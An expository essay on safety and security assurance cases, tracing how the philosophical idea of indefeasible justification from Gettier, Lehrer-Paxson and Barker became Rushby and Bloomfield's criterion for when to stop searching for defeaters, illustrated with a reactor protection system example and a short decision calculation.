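# Indefeasibility as a stopping criterion for assurance arguments

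## What is an assurance case, and why does the search for doubts need a stopping rule?

An assurance case is a structured argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe or secure enough to deploy. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. The argument serves a decision: a regulator licenses a reactor or withholds the licence, a company puts a product into service or keeps it back. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, describe its purpose as to "justify (or reject) deployment", and the words in brackets matter, since a case that could only ever come out in favour would be no use to the person deciding. (Robin Bloomfield works at the British safety consultancy Adelard, John Rushby at the Californian research institute SRI.)

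Until the mid-1970s, British law on safety at work consisted largely of detailed rules added in response to events over some 200 years. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set a goal instead and let operators choose how to meet it, so they had to produce their own evidence that an activity was safe. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) traces the safety case to that change and to the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Since Lord Cullen's report on the accident, offshore operators have had to show in a safety case that they have identified the major hazards and made the risks to people as low as reasonably practicable. Most regulated industries in Britain now use safety cases. *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases* (Diemert, 2026) describes how engineers consult them while a system is running as well as before it starts.

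Testing alone is not enough for the most demanding systems, because nobody can test them for long enough. The tolerable rate of catastrophic failure for a passenger aircraft is around one in a billion flight hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that a team with only test results would need about 115,000 years of testing to support that figure. Airliners still fly safely because their makers can combine test results with what they know about the design and how they built it. The argument in an assurance case is the explanation of why these different kinds of evidence are enough together.

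### The parts of a case

In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) says an assurance case consists of a claim, evidence, and a structured argument that leads from the evidence to the claim.

A protection system watches a plant and shuts it down when some measurement leaves its safe range. Each occasion on which it has to act is a demand. The makers claim that the system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and they offer a report of tests in which it met 4,600 simulated demands in a row without a failure. (A system that in truth failed once in every 1,000 demands would survive such a run only about one time in a hundred, which is why the report counts for something.) Assessors of some nuclear systems rely on tests of this sort, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, build their own main example on them. From the top down, the case looks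 like this:

- Top claim: the protection system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000.
- Side-claim: the test demands resemble those that the plant will produce, and the outcome of one test does not affect the next.
- Subclaim: the system met 4,600 successive test demands without a failure.
- Evidence: the test report.

Two argument steps hold these parts together. The lower one goes from a document, the report, to a statement about what happened in the test hall. The upper one goes from what happened in the test hall to what will happen in the plant, which is a much longer way. The side-claim is there to cover the distance. Without it the upper step is inductive, meaning that the subclaim makes the top claim likely but does not guarantee it. With it the makers aim at a deductive step, in which the top claim must be true if the subclaim and the side-claim are. (Strictly, the statistics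 deliver the figure of one in 1,000 only at a stated level of confidence, here about 99 per cent, and a careful top claim would include that level.)

The side-claim needs its own support, such as records of past demands at similar plants. In larger cases, a side-claim often concerns a list. For example, a team may argue that a system is safe because it has dealt with each hazard on its list. This step is deductive only if the list contains every hazard, alone and in combination, and someone must claim that it does and justify that claim.

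### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in an argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim it can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that there may be unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up.

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein sort defeaters into three kinds, using the argument "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird" as an example. A defeater can be a counterexample to the conclusion, as when Tweety is a penguin. It can show that the premise is wrong, as when Tweety is a bat. Or it can leave the conclusion in doubt even though the premise is true, as when Tweety is a chick of a species that flies.

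All three kinds of defeater could apply to the argument for the protection system. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as the same model failing on three of its first 200 demands at another plant. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. The system passed 4,600 tests, but the engineers simulated only slow rises in temperature, and the plant can also produce sudden ones. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself. For example, the equipment that logged the tests may have missed some failures.

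Sources classify defeaters differently. The scheme of three matches the three points at which an argument can be attacked (its conclusion, its inference, its premises) in Prakken's formal theory, set out in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*. But the standard for Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing assurance cases as diagrams, names only rebuttal and undercutting, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). Bloomfield and Rushby used the same two in 2020, and classed as undercutting a case in which engineers had checked a testing tool against an earlier version of the system. Goodenough and colleagues class a very similar fault, the review of an out-of-date design, as undermining. The label matters little in deciding when to stop looking for doubts, because a true defeater of any kind can take away the support for the top claim.

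*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) uses "doubt" for a defeater that nobody has yet investigated. Investigation either refutes or sustains it. If the logging equipment did miss failures, the makers must repeat the tests, change the system, or openly accept the flaw as a small enough risk. Until they do one of these, the subclaim and the top claim count as unsupported, and the case stays "open".

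Many defeaters go unnoticed even in honest work. The usual explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. The people who write an assurance case are especially prone to it because their task is to argue for the system. Someone who expects the protection system to work will read 4,600 successes as proof that it does, and may never ask what the test demands left out. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that they come in only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. The two therefore want the search for defeaters to be a deliberate and documented part of the work, as the search for hazards already is in safety engineering. One of their suggestions is a countercase, in which a separate team tries to show that the top claim is false. That team has the easier job because it needs only one strong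 defeater.

Eliminative argumentation takes this attitude to its limit, supporting a claim only by removing reasons to doubt it. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon's account of scientific method in 1620. To show that a newly installed light works, one would start from the claim that it is faulty, list what could make it so (the bulb, the switch, the wiring) and rule out each in turn. On this view, a successful test has no value until someone can name the doubt it removes. Goodenough and colleagues express the resulting confidence as a pair of numbers, the doubts eliminated out of the doubts identified. In their worked example, on whether a medical device's keypad markings are unambiguous, they eliminate four of six doubts and write 4|6, which is neither a fraction nor a probability. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, used the method for its 2018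 certification after years of more conventional cases. The company's impression, unsupported by measurement, is that the method makes a case more honest.

The pair of numbers can also make a team look better for thinking of fewer doubts. A team that thinks of two doubts and removes both scores 2|2, which is total confidence on this scale, while a team that thinks of twenty and removes eighteen still has two to explain. Goodenough and colleagues say that the second number is less interesting and that readers should look at the remaining doubts. But that list may be short because the team was thorough or because it failed to think of more doubts.

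### Why the search does not end by itself

Suppose a reviewer of the protection system raises the doubt about the logging equipment, and the makers reply with a calibration certificate. The reviewer can then ask whether the certificate belongs to this piece of equipment, and whether the laboratory followed its own procedure when issuing it. An audit of the laboratory could answer the second question, but the reviewer could then doubt the auditor. Every answer rests on further evidence, which a sufficiently stubborn reviewer can also doubt. Goodenough and colleagues admit that in principle this goes on "ad infinitum". In practice, they write, people stop when a point is "sufficiently obvious that no further doubts are credible". They accept that this is a judgement, and claim that their method records it so that others can review it.

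The obviousness of an answer helps somewhat against this regress, but not with doubts that nobody has thought of. In the keypad example, the engineers list three design errors that could lead a user to enter a wrong value: keys placed so that a finger presses two at once, markings that different users read differently, and keys that register twice. Even if they eliminated all three, the device could still be dangerous because of a fourth, such as markings that wear off with use. The example's diagram includes this possibility as an undercutting defeater, which states that the list of errors may be incomplete.

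Nobody can tell from a list of doubts whether it is complete, and adding "there are no others" only creates another claim to defend. This is the completeness problem, the difficulty of knowing that a search for defeaters has missed none that matter. A team can partly address it with evidence about the search, for example that competent people used an accepted method of hazard analysis. But Bloomfield and colleagues remark in passing that hazard analysis "can never be declared perfect". Catalogues of typical defeaters can remind a team what to look for, but *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) presents its catalogue, drawn from published cases, only as an initial guide that is expected to evolve.

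A strict rule about known defeaters does not solve the problem either. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies these methods to the most advanced AI models, holds that a case is incomplete until its authors have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt (one they have examined and knowingly left in place). They can follow this rule strictly for every defeater on their list, but for any that are not on it, they can only keep looking.

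Work on real assurance cases often ends because the money runs out or the delivery date arrives. Rushby accepts that engineers must explore "potentially infinite spaces with only finite resources", and he thinks it reasonable to spend in proportion to the risk. But running out of money or time is not evidence about the system. A case closed on the last day of the contract may look the same whether the final week of searching turned up no new defeaters or five.

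Other projects use a checklist to decide when to stop. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs. This can work very well. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airplane incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements, which the guidelines do not cover. But DO-178C gives no explicit reason why these objectives are enough. The good record can substitute for that reason as long as a new system resembles the old ones. With an unfamiliar design or a new method of checking, it is hard to know how much evidence the record provides.

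At sign-off, evaluators recommend for or against deployment. They try to understand the argument as a whole and look closely at a few areas, rather than repeating the developers' work. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that they finish with a "sentencing statement" that sets out their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision. This provides much more than a signature, which shows only that a responsible person was satisfied. But evaluators still need a standard for deciding when they should be satisfied, and the duty to write a statement does not provide one.

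A later reader also cannot count on the project's records to explain why the search ended where it did. Gohar and colleagues, who drew on 46 papers, describe the handling of defeaters as ad hoc and poorly documented, and they ask teams to record, among other things, their reason for dismissing a defeater. Their evidence comes from published research and their own experience with assurance cases. They did not inspect industrial files, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

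A stopping criterion for an assurance case must define when the search for defeaters may end because the case is good enough to decide on. Budgets, dates, checklists and signatures also fix when the work ends, but they don't establish that the case is good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby propose the indefeasibility criterion, an idea from the philosophy of knowledge, which requires that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision the case supports. In 2024 they wrote that indefeasibility provides the "stopping condition" for both the development and the assessment of a case, so the makers of the protection system and its assessors would use the same test to decide when to stop.

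## What did philosophers mean by an undefeated justification?

Rushby took the idea of indefeasibility from epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies knowledge, where philosophers had been trying to define what it is to know something. The traditional definition goes back to Plato's dialogues. According to the encyclopedia article *Propositional Knowledge, Definition of*, it holds that a person knows something if it is true, the person believes it, and the person has a justification for believing it. The justification is meant to rule out luck, which philosophers since Plato have held to be incompatible with knowledge, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*. A gambler who believes a horse will win because he likes its name does not know that it will win, even if it does.

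### Justified, true and still not knowledge

A justified belief can be true by luck. In an example of Bertrand Russell's, Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. If she had looked ten minutes earlier, she would have concluded the same thing and been wrong. Reading a clock is an ordinary way to justify a belief about the time, so Alice has a justified true belief, but few people would say that she knows what time it is.

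Gettier (1963) made the problem famous with two cases of this kind. In one of them, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. There is nothing wrong with the inference, since an either-or statement is true as long as one half of it is. As it happens, Jones owns no Ford (he is driving a rented car), and Brown, by sheer coincidence, is in Barcelona. So Smith believes something true and has good grounds for it, and Gettier concluded that he still does not know it. (Russell's clock appears in a book of 1948. Rushby dates it to 1912, perhaps because Russell had already made essentially the same point in that year, as Goldman (1967) noted.)

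*The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) describes the pattern as "bad luck" followed by "good luck". Something goes wrong with the justification, and then a coincidence makes the belief true anyway. Suppose the makers of the protection system had broken logging equipment that would have recorded a success whatever happened, but the system is in fact as reliable as they claim. Their top claim is true, and they have a report of 4,600 successful tests to justify it, but they don't know that it is true, just as Alice doesn't know the time.

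More than 3,000 papers have cited Gettier's three-page paper, many of them offering new cases or a new proposal for what is missing. *Justified True Belief* (Verhaegh, 2025) shows that the search for exact conditions of knowledge began before Gettier. Frank Ramsey had suggested in 1929 that a belief must come from a reliable process to count as knowledge. Rushby objects that someone then has to define a reliable process, and Alice's case shows why that is hard, because reading a clock is usually reliable. He prefers a proposal about facts that the believer has missed.

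### A truth that would spoil the justification

There is a fact about Alice's clock that would leave her with no reason to trust it if anyone told her. According to the defeasibility condition, nobody has knowledge where such a fact exists. Let S be a person, p what S believes, and e the evidence on which S believes it. Then:

> S knows p on evidence e only if there is no truth d such that e and d together fail to justify p.

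For Alice, e is the position of the clock's hands and d is the fact that the clock has stopped. For Smith, d is the fact that Jones owns no Ford. In both cases d defeats the justification, even though neither Alice nor Smith knows about it.

S must also believe p and have a justification for it, but p's truth doesn't need to be a separate requirement, because the condition guarantees it when met in full. If p is false, then "p is false" is itself a truth, and nobody who adds it to their evidence can still be justified in believing p.

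Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed one of the original versions in a 1969 paper whose title, *Knowledge: Undefeated Justified True Belief*, states its thesis. Hauptli (2013) goes through their argument step by step in his *Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge"*. Lehrer and Paxson apply the condition only to knowledge that is justified by some other statement. They allow for basic knowledge, which rests on no other statement, but take no position on whether any exists. Everything that an assurance case supports rests on something else, so the condition would apply to all of it. Their first definition of defeat matches the simple one above, except that it refers to evidence that "completely" justifies a belief, and they then found that it rules out too much.

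### Tom Grabit and his mother

A professor sees Tom Grabit, a student, take a book from the library and hide it. He knows Tom well and has a clear view, and Tom did take the book. Unknown to the professor, Tom's mother has said that Tom was nowhere near the library that day, but that his twin brother John was. Also unknown to the professor, Mrs Grabit is a pathological liar, and John does not exist. (In later versions of the story she has dementia.)

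Lehrer and Paxson think that the professor knows that Tom took the book, and it is hard to disagree. But Mrs Grabit, whom the professor has never met, did tell her invented story. If he learned only that she had told it, he could no longer be sure which brother he had seen. By the simple condition, he therefore does not know who took the book, because adding a truth to his evidence would undermine his justification.

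Her statement is a misleading defeater, true information that would wrongly overturn a sound conclusion unless further facts were also known. A faulty test rig that reports a failure in a sound system creates the same problem in engineering. Hauptli takes another example from a textbook by Jack Crumley. Guests at a wedding watch a priest they all know marry two of their friends, and they correctly believe that the couple is married. They don't know that the bishop has gone mad and denounced the priest as a fraud. If they heard only that the bishop had denounced him, which is true, they would have reason to doubt the marriage.

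A usable condition has to count the stopped clock as a threat to knowledge, but not Mrs Grabit or the bishop. Lehrer and Paxson tried to distinguish the cases by what the believer is entitled to reject. Smith's conclusion depends on his justified belief that Jones owns a Ford, so the fact that Jones doesn't own one contradicts something Smith relies on. The professor has no opinion about what Mrs Grabit said and no grounds for one, and his conclusion does not depend on her silence. Lehrer and Paxson therefore added that a truth defeats a justification only if the believer is completely justified in thinking it false.

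This fails for a technical reason. Suppose that the professor has excellent evidence that he was born in Miami, but was in fact born in Tampa, and consider the statement "the professor was born in Tampa, and Mrs Grabit said that Tom was away". It is true. The professor is completely justified in thinking it false, because all his evidence is against the first half. Together with what he saw, it fails to justify his belief about Tom, because of the second half. So it counts as a defeater, and a mistake about his birthplace costs him his knowledge of the theft. To block such combinations, Lehrer and Paxson added a fourth clause. In their final version, a statement d defeats the justification that e gives S for believing p if and only if:

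1. d is true;
2. e and d together do not completely justify S in believing p;
3. S is completely justified in believing that d is false;
4. whenever something that follows logically from d would also spoil the justification when added to e, S is completely justified in believing that to be false as well.

The combined statement implies that Mrs Grabit said what she did. That alone spoils the justification, but the professor has no grounds for thinking that she didn't say it. The combined statement therefore fails the fourth clause, so it doesn't defeat his justification and he keeps his knowledge.

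The repair may give the wrong result when the twin is real. Barker (1976), in *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt You?*, describes a version in which Smith is the witness, Tom is again the thief, and Tom has an identical twin who was in the library at the time. Smith could not have told the two apart, and most people would say that he did not know which of them he saw. But Smith had never thought about twins. It is doubtful that he was completely justified in believing that there was no twin in the building, and if he was not, Lehrer and Paxson's third clause treats the real twin as harmless, just as it does the imaginary one.

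The word "completely" is also a problem. Hauptli cites an objection by Ralph Baergen, who wrote another textbook. If complete justification means the highest possible degree, people rarely or never have it, and they know very little. If a lower degree is enough, someone has to say how high it must be and why. Engineers who ask for "adequate" justification must answer the same question.

### Every truth, however one learns it

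Peter Klein's 1971 definition drops Lehrer and Paxson's restriction to truths that contradict something the believer has a right to assume. As Barker restates the definition, a justified true belief is knowledge if and only if the original justification would survive the discovery of any other truth, however the believer discovered it.

This gives the right answer about the real twin, since Smith would lose his justification if he learned that Tom had a double in the building. But the imaginary twin becomes a problem again, because Smith could hear what Mrs Grabit said from a neighbour who doesn't mention her illness, and he would then lose his justification too. Barker considers Klein's theory too strong for this reason.

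The obvious response is to sort true defeaters into genuine and misleading ones and let only the genuine ones destroy knowledge. Crumley's textbook calls a defeater misleading if further evidence would defeat it and restore the original justification. The bishop's denunciation is misleading because the news of his madness would cancel it. But this test counts too many defeaters as misleading. In Barker's story, the real twin was studying in another part of the library. If Smith learned that as well, he would again have good reason to think that Tom was the thief. The test would therefore make the real twin a misleading defeater and wrongly imply that Smith knew all along.

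Barker replies that learning where the twin was gives Smith a new justification rather than restoring his original one. Smith used to rely on his eyes alone, and now he also relies on information about the twin's whereabouts. In the case of the imaginary twin, once Smith knows that Mrs Grabit is demented, he can go on believing what he saw for exactly the reason he had before. Anyone who uses the distinction between genuine and misleading defeaters has to separate restoring a justification from replacing it.

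A requirement of no undefeated defeaters also "seems to invite an infinite regress", as Rushby remarks. The mother's claim defeats the sighting, and her illness defeats her claim, but some other truth might cast doubt on the diagnosis, and yet another might remove that doubt. One can escape the regress by considering all the truths together and asking whether the justification is ultimately undefeated. Under John Pollock's definition, a person is objectively justified in a belief if the argument for it is ultimately undefeated relative to the set of all truths. This ends the regress in theory, but only for someone who knows all the truths.

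### What Barker argued

Barker's theory is a version of this idea. He thinks that a person who knows something can always learn more without losing what they already know. He calls a justification "absolute" when, for every other truth, there is some way of coming to believe it justifiably while still believing the conclusion on the original basis alone. He then defines knowledge as absolutely justified true belief.

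This condition replaces Klein's "every way" of learning a truth with "some way", which is enough to distinguish the imaginary twin from the real one. Smith can learn what Mrs Grabit said as part of the full story, including her illness, and keep his reason for believing that Tom did it. But no way of learning that a real twin was in the library would let him still rely on the sighting alone.

Barker tests the theory on several other cases. In one, Smith sees Jones's valid title to a Ford and concludes that Jones owns one. A bomb has recently destroyed that car, but Jones has since won another Ford in a raffle. Smith never consciously assumed anything false, but he would lose his justification if he learned that the first car was destroyed, so he does not know that Jones owns a Ford. In another case, Smith concludes that at least one colleague owns a Ford, based on independent evidence about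 each of two colleagues, Jones and Brown. He is wrong about Jones but right about Brown. His evidence about Brown would still be enough if he found out about Jones, so he does know. Similarly, a false item in an assurance case would not have to defeat the conclusion, provided that the remaining evidence was enough to support it.

Barker also answers the complaint that his theory is too weak. Suppose that mothers in Mrs Grabit's position are usually reliable. Then it looks like a happy accident that this one was demented and that Smith was right, and an accident is what the theory was supposed to exclude. Barker replies that the objector demands a world without misleading evidence, which is more than anyone ordinarily means by knowledge. People who think they know something, he says, do not have to fear the whole truth, though they may well fear partial truths. (Carried too far, this attitude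 would let people dismiss any contrary evidence as misleading, a difficulty known as the dogmatism paradox.)

The reply works when Smith is an eyewitness and the mother is demented, but less well as Barker varies the story. If Mrs Grabit is sane and lied to protect her son, Barker thinks it is no longer very clear that Smith knows, and if Smith merely read about the theft in a newspaper, Barker leans towards saying that he does not. If the twin is real, the answer depends on how far away he was. A twin who had a car accident on his way to the library leaves the matter open, while one who died a thousand miles away three days earlier seems to do little harm to Smith's claim to know. Barker counts this in his favour, because the theory becomes vague just where the ordinary word "know" does. That is a fair point about a definition, but the vagueness makes the theory less useful for deciding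 actual cases.

### Defeat by facts and defeat by reasons

"Defeat" can mean that a truth prevents a belief from being knowledge, or that a person is no longer justified in believing something. Baergen, whom Hauptli quotes, distinguishes the two by calling the first kind of fact a defeater and the second an overrider. A defeater would remove the person's justification if they learned of it, while an overrider is a fact they have learned that has already removed it. As long as Alice doesn't know that the clock has stopped, this fact is a defeater, and her belief is justified but isn't knowledge. If a passer-by tells her, the fact becomes an overrider, and she should stop believing that it is two o'clock, even though it is.

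A falsehood can have the same effect as an overrider if there is good reason to accept it. If the clock is working but an honest, confused caretaker tells Alice that it stopped yesterday, she should not go on relying on it either. Whether she keeps her justification depends on what she has reason to accept, but the defeasibility condition depends only on what is true, and she may never find out whether she meets it.

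Engineers use "defeater" differently again. In an assurance case, a reviewer's objection counts as a defeater as soon as someone writes it down, even if investigation later shows that it was groundless. Philosophers would not call a groundless objection a defeater, but they would count a real flaw as one even if nobody ever thought of it.

The believer cannot use the condition as a test, because it concerns truths the believer may be unaware of. It is part of an analysis of knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* explains is a statement that S knows that p if and only if certain conditions hold. Such a statement can be correct even when nobody can tell whether the conditions hold. For example, a winning lottery ticket is correctly defined as one whose number matches the draw, but that definition doesn't help anyone choose a ticket.

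Barker makes the point in answer to the sceptic, who argues that people know almost nothing because they cannot rule out that an evil genius is manipulating their beliefs. On Barker's theory, people have knowledge only if there is no evil genius, but they don't have to be justified in believing that there isn't one. That justification matters only to whether they know that they know. So the sceptic may be able to show that nobody is entitled to claim knowledge, but that wouldn't show that nobody has it. Barker admits that his theory doesn't help the dogmatist either, who would still have to show that people know a great deal.

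In *Still a New Problem for Defeasibility* (2016), John Williams draws the harsher conclusion that the theory makes it impossible to know that one knows anything learned from experience. He is answering Rodrigo Borges, who held that Klein had already dealt with a version of this objection. *Defeasibility and gettierization* (2016) defends the theory, arguing that several other supposedly fatal objections fail. Claims about a machine's safety rest on experience, so if Williams and the theory are both right, a team could know that its system is safe but could never know that it knows this.

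### What Rushby kept and what he changed

Rushby uses the same clock example but faults Alice's reasoning. If it were an assurance case, he writes, critics would object that it ignored the possibility that the clock was wrong or faulty. Lehrer and Paxson or Barker could grant that her justification was good enough as far as it went and attribute the failure to the facts. Rushby thinks she should have looked for evidence that the clock was running. He keeps the idea that a belief should withstand further information, but makes it part of the standard for a good justification rather than the definition of knowledge. In his slides for *The Indefeasibility Criterion For Effective Assurance Cases*, he calls it "a criterion for justification, not knowledge".

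His reason is that only an omniscient being could know what is true, and that well-justified belief is the best people can achieve. He mentions Tom Grabit and the regress, then chooses "to part company with epistemology". Many of the finer distinctions concern badly justified beliefs that happen to be true, and he has no use for those. It is sensible to set these lucky cases aside, because no regulator should license a reactor on the basis of a belief that is true only by chance. It is less clear that engineers can ignore the work on misleading defeaters, since they also have to decide which evidence against their arguments to believe.

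The larger change is in the wording. Rushby defines a case as indefeasibly justified when there is no new information that would cause people to retract their belief in it, "or, more realistically, we cannot imagine any". The first condition is the philosophers' own, and by the argument given earlier, any belief that meets it is true. An engineer who could establish that it holds would therefore have established the truth that Rushby reserves for the omniscient. People can meet the second condition, but it does not guarantee that the belief is true. A team that sincerely cannot think of any way for its logging equipment to fail meets it whether or not the equipment works.

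Rushby (2017), in slides for a January 2017 talk, paraphrases Barker as saying that with an indefeasibly justified belief, "what you don't know can't hurt you!" Barker's claim was about people who have knowledge, and by "hurt" he meant the loss of a justification. On his theory the claim holds for them by definition, because they could learn any truth they have missed, if necessary as part of the full story, and still keep their justification. It does not hold for people who merely can't think of any more doubts. They may still have missed a truth, and in a reactor or an aircraft, missing it can lead to physical harm as well as a failed argument.

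## What does the criterion require of an assurance case?

Rushby and Bloomfield have reworded the indefeasibility criterion several times since 2016, and the changes affect what a team must do before it may stop looking for doubts. In the summary of *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017), which began as summer-school lectures in 2016, Rushby requires people to have considered everything that can go wrong so thoroughly that "there is no new information that could change our assessment". Later in the text he adds the milder alternative quoted earlier, that people cannot imagine any such information. Rushby's paper for a November 2016 workshop in Japan includes both versions in its opening summary.

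In June 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby used the same double wording in the second version of their manifesto for Assurance 2.0, their method for building and assessing assurance cases. The third version no longer mentions imagination. It requires people to be sure that they have attended to all identified doubts and that "no credible doubts remain that would change the conclusion". Bloomfield and Rushby add that there will always be residual doubts, which are acceptable if people have made a conscious decision about them. In 2024, they expressed the standard as a state of mind, requiring people to have countered the credible doubts so thoroughly that "we are confident none remain that could change the decision".

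The most recent wordings are shorter. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a two-page summary of the method, requires that "no credible new information would change the judgement". *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses almost the same phrase and notes that indefeasible assurance is not certainty. Apart from the word "credible", this is the strict version of 2016. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) instead considers whether the people who build, assess and approve a system understand it well enough to decide. He proposes a document that would justify why their understanding is sufficient and explain how others can challenge it, and he treats any such account as open to revision.

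### Four readings

Four different requirements are mixed together in these wordings:

- Factual reading: for every truth t, people who added t to their evidence would still make the same decision.
- Imagination reading: for every piece of information i that the people involved can think of and cannot rule out, they would still make the same decision if they learned i.
- Recorded-doubts reading: for every doubt d in the file, someone has resolved d or knowingly accepted it.
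- Confidence reading: there is good reason to be confident that, for every remaining doubt d, the decision would stay the same if d proved true.

(The words "cannot rule out" are necessary in the imagination reading. Anyone can imagine a report that the same model of protection system failed at another plant yesterday, so without them nobody would ever meet the condition.)

In the confidence reading, "every" comes after "confident", so a team could have good reason to believe that no important doubt remains, even if it can't list every possible doubt. Similarly, a fire warden who has walked through all the rooms can have good reason to believe that nobody is left in the building, even without a list of everyone who was in it.

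Nobody can confirm that a case meets the criterion on the factual reading, because that would require checking every truth, but a single discovery can show that it does not. A team can check the imagination reading by asking its members, but the answer depends on whom it asks. If the team hires an experienced sceptic, it may stop meeting the condition even though the system has not changed. Anyone with access to the file can check whether each recorded doubt has an outcome next to it. Bloomfield and Rushby have software that shows which defeaters are still active, but it does not check whether the outcomes are right. An assessor can examine the grounds for confidence, such as who searched for doubts and how, but two competent assessors may disagree about whether those grounds are good enough.

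Only the factual reading guarantees that the system is safe, because if the system were unsafe, that fact would change the decision. The makers of the protection system could meet the other three conditions and still be wrong. Suppose a reputable laboratory made a mistake when calibrating their logging equipment, so the equipment missed the failures, and nobody had reason to suspect it. The file would be in order, nobody could think of anything else to check, and the makers' confidence would be reasonable. The factual reading doesn't imply the other three conditions either. A system may be safe, with nothing left to discover that would count against it, while an engineer still has a reasonable worry about one of its relays and an entry in the file is open.

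Neither the imagination reading nor the recorded-doubts reading implies the other. If an engineer keeps to herself a worry that would change the decision, the file can still be complete. A file with an open entry about a misspelt label is incomplete, even if no one can think of anything that would change the decision. The confidence reading comes closest to implying another, since people who are confident that nothing important remains should not have an important doubt in mind, but this depends on how much confidence is enough. Someone who gives a single serious doubt a 3 per cent chance of being right is 97 per cent confident that it is wrong, so if 97 per cent is enough, the case can pass with the doubt still open.

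The third version of the manifesto contains a sentence that fits none of the four readings: "Indefeasibility is lost when there may be doubts that we do not know about". Taken literally, this rules out every assurance case, because there may always be doubts that nobody knows about, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede just before it that people cannot be certain of their beliefs. The sentence is stricter than the factual reading, because a case with no unknown doubts would still fail if its authors could not exclude them.

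They probably meant something weaker, that a case loses its standing when there is a particular reason to suspect unknown doubts. A team that analysed the hazards of normal operation but never looked at maintenance would have such a reason. This interpretation matches the 2024 wording, which requires people to be confident that no important doubt remains. This confidence has to extend to doubts that nobody has recorded. Bloomfield and Rushby explain their 2024 definition as meaning that people have identified the doubts and are confident that these will not change the decision, which covers only known doubts. But their conclusion mentions "overlooked or unresolved doubts", which include doubts that nobody has recorded.

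### What it takes to change the decision

A small calculation shows which doubts matter. Let deploying a safe protection system be worth 1, deploying an unsafe one −99, and withholding the system 0. If p is the probability that the system is unsafe, deploying it is worth on average:

> (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−99) = 1 − 100p

This is positive as long as p is below 0.01. Suppose the team puts p at 0.002, so that deploying is worth 0.8.

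The team also thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that the logging equipment missed some failures. If it did, p would rise to 0.05 and deploying would be worth −4.0, so the team would withhold the system and get 0 instead. Finding out in time would therefore save 4.0 with a probability of 0.03, so it is worth 0.12, or about an eighth of the benefit of a safe system. (The estimate of 0.002 already includes this doubt, which contributes 0.03 × 0.05, or 0.0015, three quarters of the total risk.) The value of 0.12 assumes that an investigation would settle the matter for certain and that the team could not repair the system. If the team could repair it, finding out would be worth more.

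The equipment is probably fine, so investigating this doubt will probably not change the decision. The criterion still counts the doubt because it depends on what people would do if the doubt proved true. The 2024 wording also refers to the decision, whereas the manifesto referred to the conclusion. This difference matters when the possible harm is large, because a doubt can then change what people ought to do without changing what they believe. At a p of 0.05, for example, there is still a 95 per cent chance that the system is safe, and many people would go on believing that it is, but they should no longer deploy it.

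Small doubts need different treatment because together they can change a decision that none would change alone. Suppose the team has five further doubts, each of which would add 0.002 to p if it proved true. One would bring p to 0.004, and deploying would still be worth 0.6. Four would bring it to 0.010, where deploying and withholding are equally good. All five would bring it to 0.012, and deploying would be worth −0.2. A team that considered each doubt separately would therefore dismiss all five and could still be wrong to deploy.

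The criterion must therefore cover sets of doubts, so that no set remains that would change the decision if every doubt in it proved true. Five doubts form 31 sets, and twenty form more than a million, so nobody can examine them all. If the effects add up, examining the set of all the doubts is enough. But some doubts interact. If a plant has two independent shutdown channels, for example, the failure of either one may be harmless but the failure of both may be a disaster, which adding the separate effects would not show.

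Bloomfield and Rushby are aware of the problem, although their short definitions don't mention it. They require a list of hazards to cover combinations, and they warn that minor risks can accumulate. For example, when people have to review warnings that a program-checking tool could not settle, they write that "10 might be OK, but not 100". Under one of their formulas, if several subclaims together guarantee a claim, the probability that the claim is false is at most the sum of the subclaims' probabilities of being false, whether or not the subclaims are independent. With five subclaims that each have a 0.002 chance of being false, this upper limit is 0.010, and the team could no longer be sure of staying below its threshold. The limit soon becomes very pessimistic in larger arguments, so Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the formula for general use.

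The likelihood that the small doubts will prove true together also matters. If each of the five has a 3 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about one in 40 million. But if they all depend on one assumption in the test plan, that chance could be close to 3 per cent. As worded, the criterion does not distinguish between these situations unless "credible" is read as doing so.

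### Stopping when the answer costs too much

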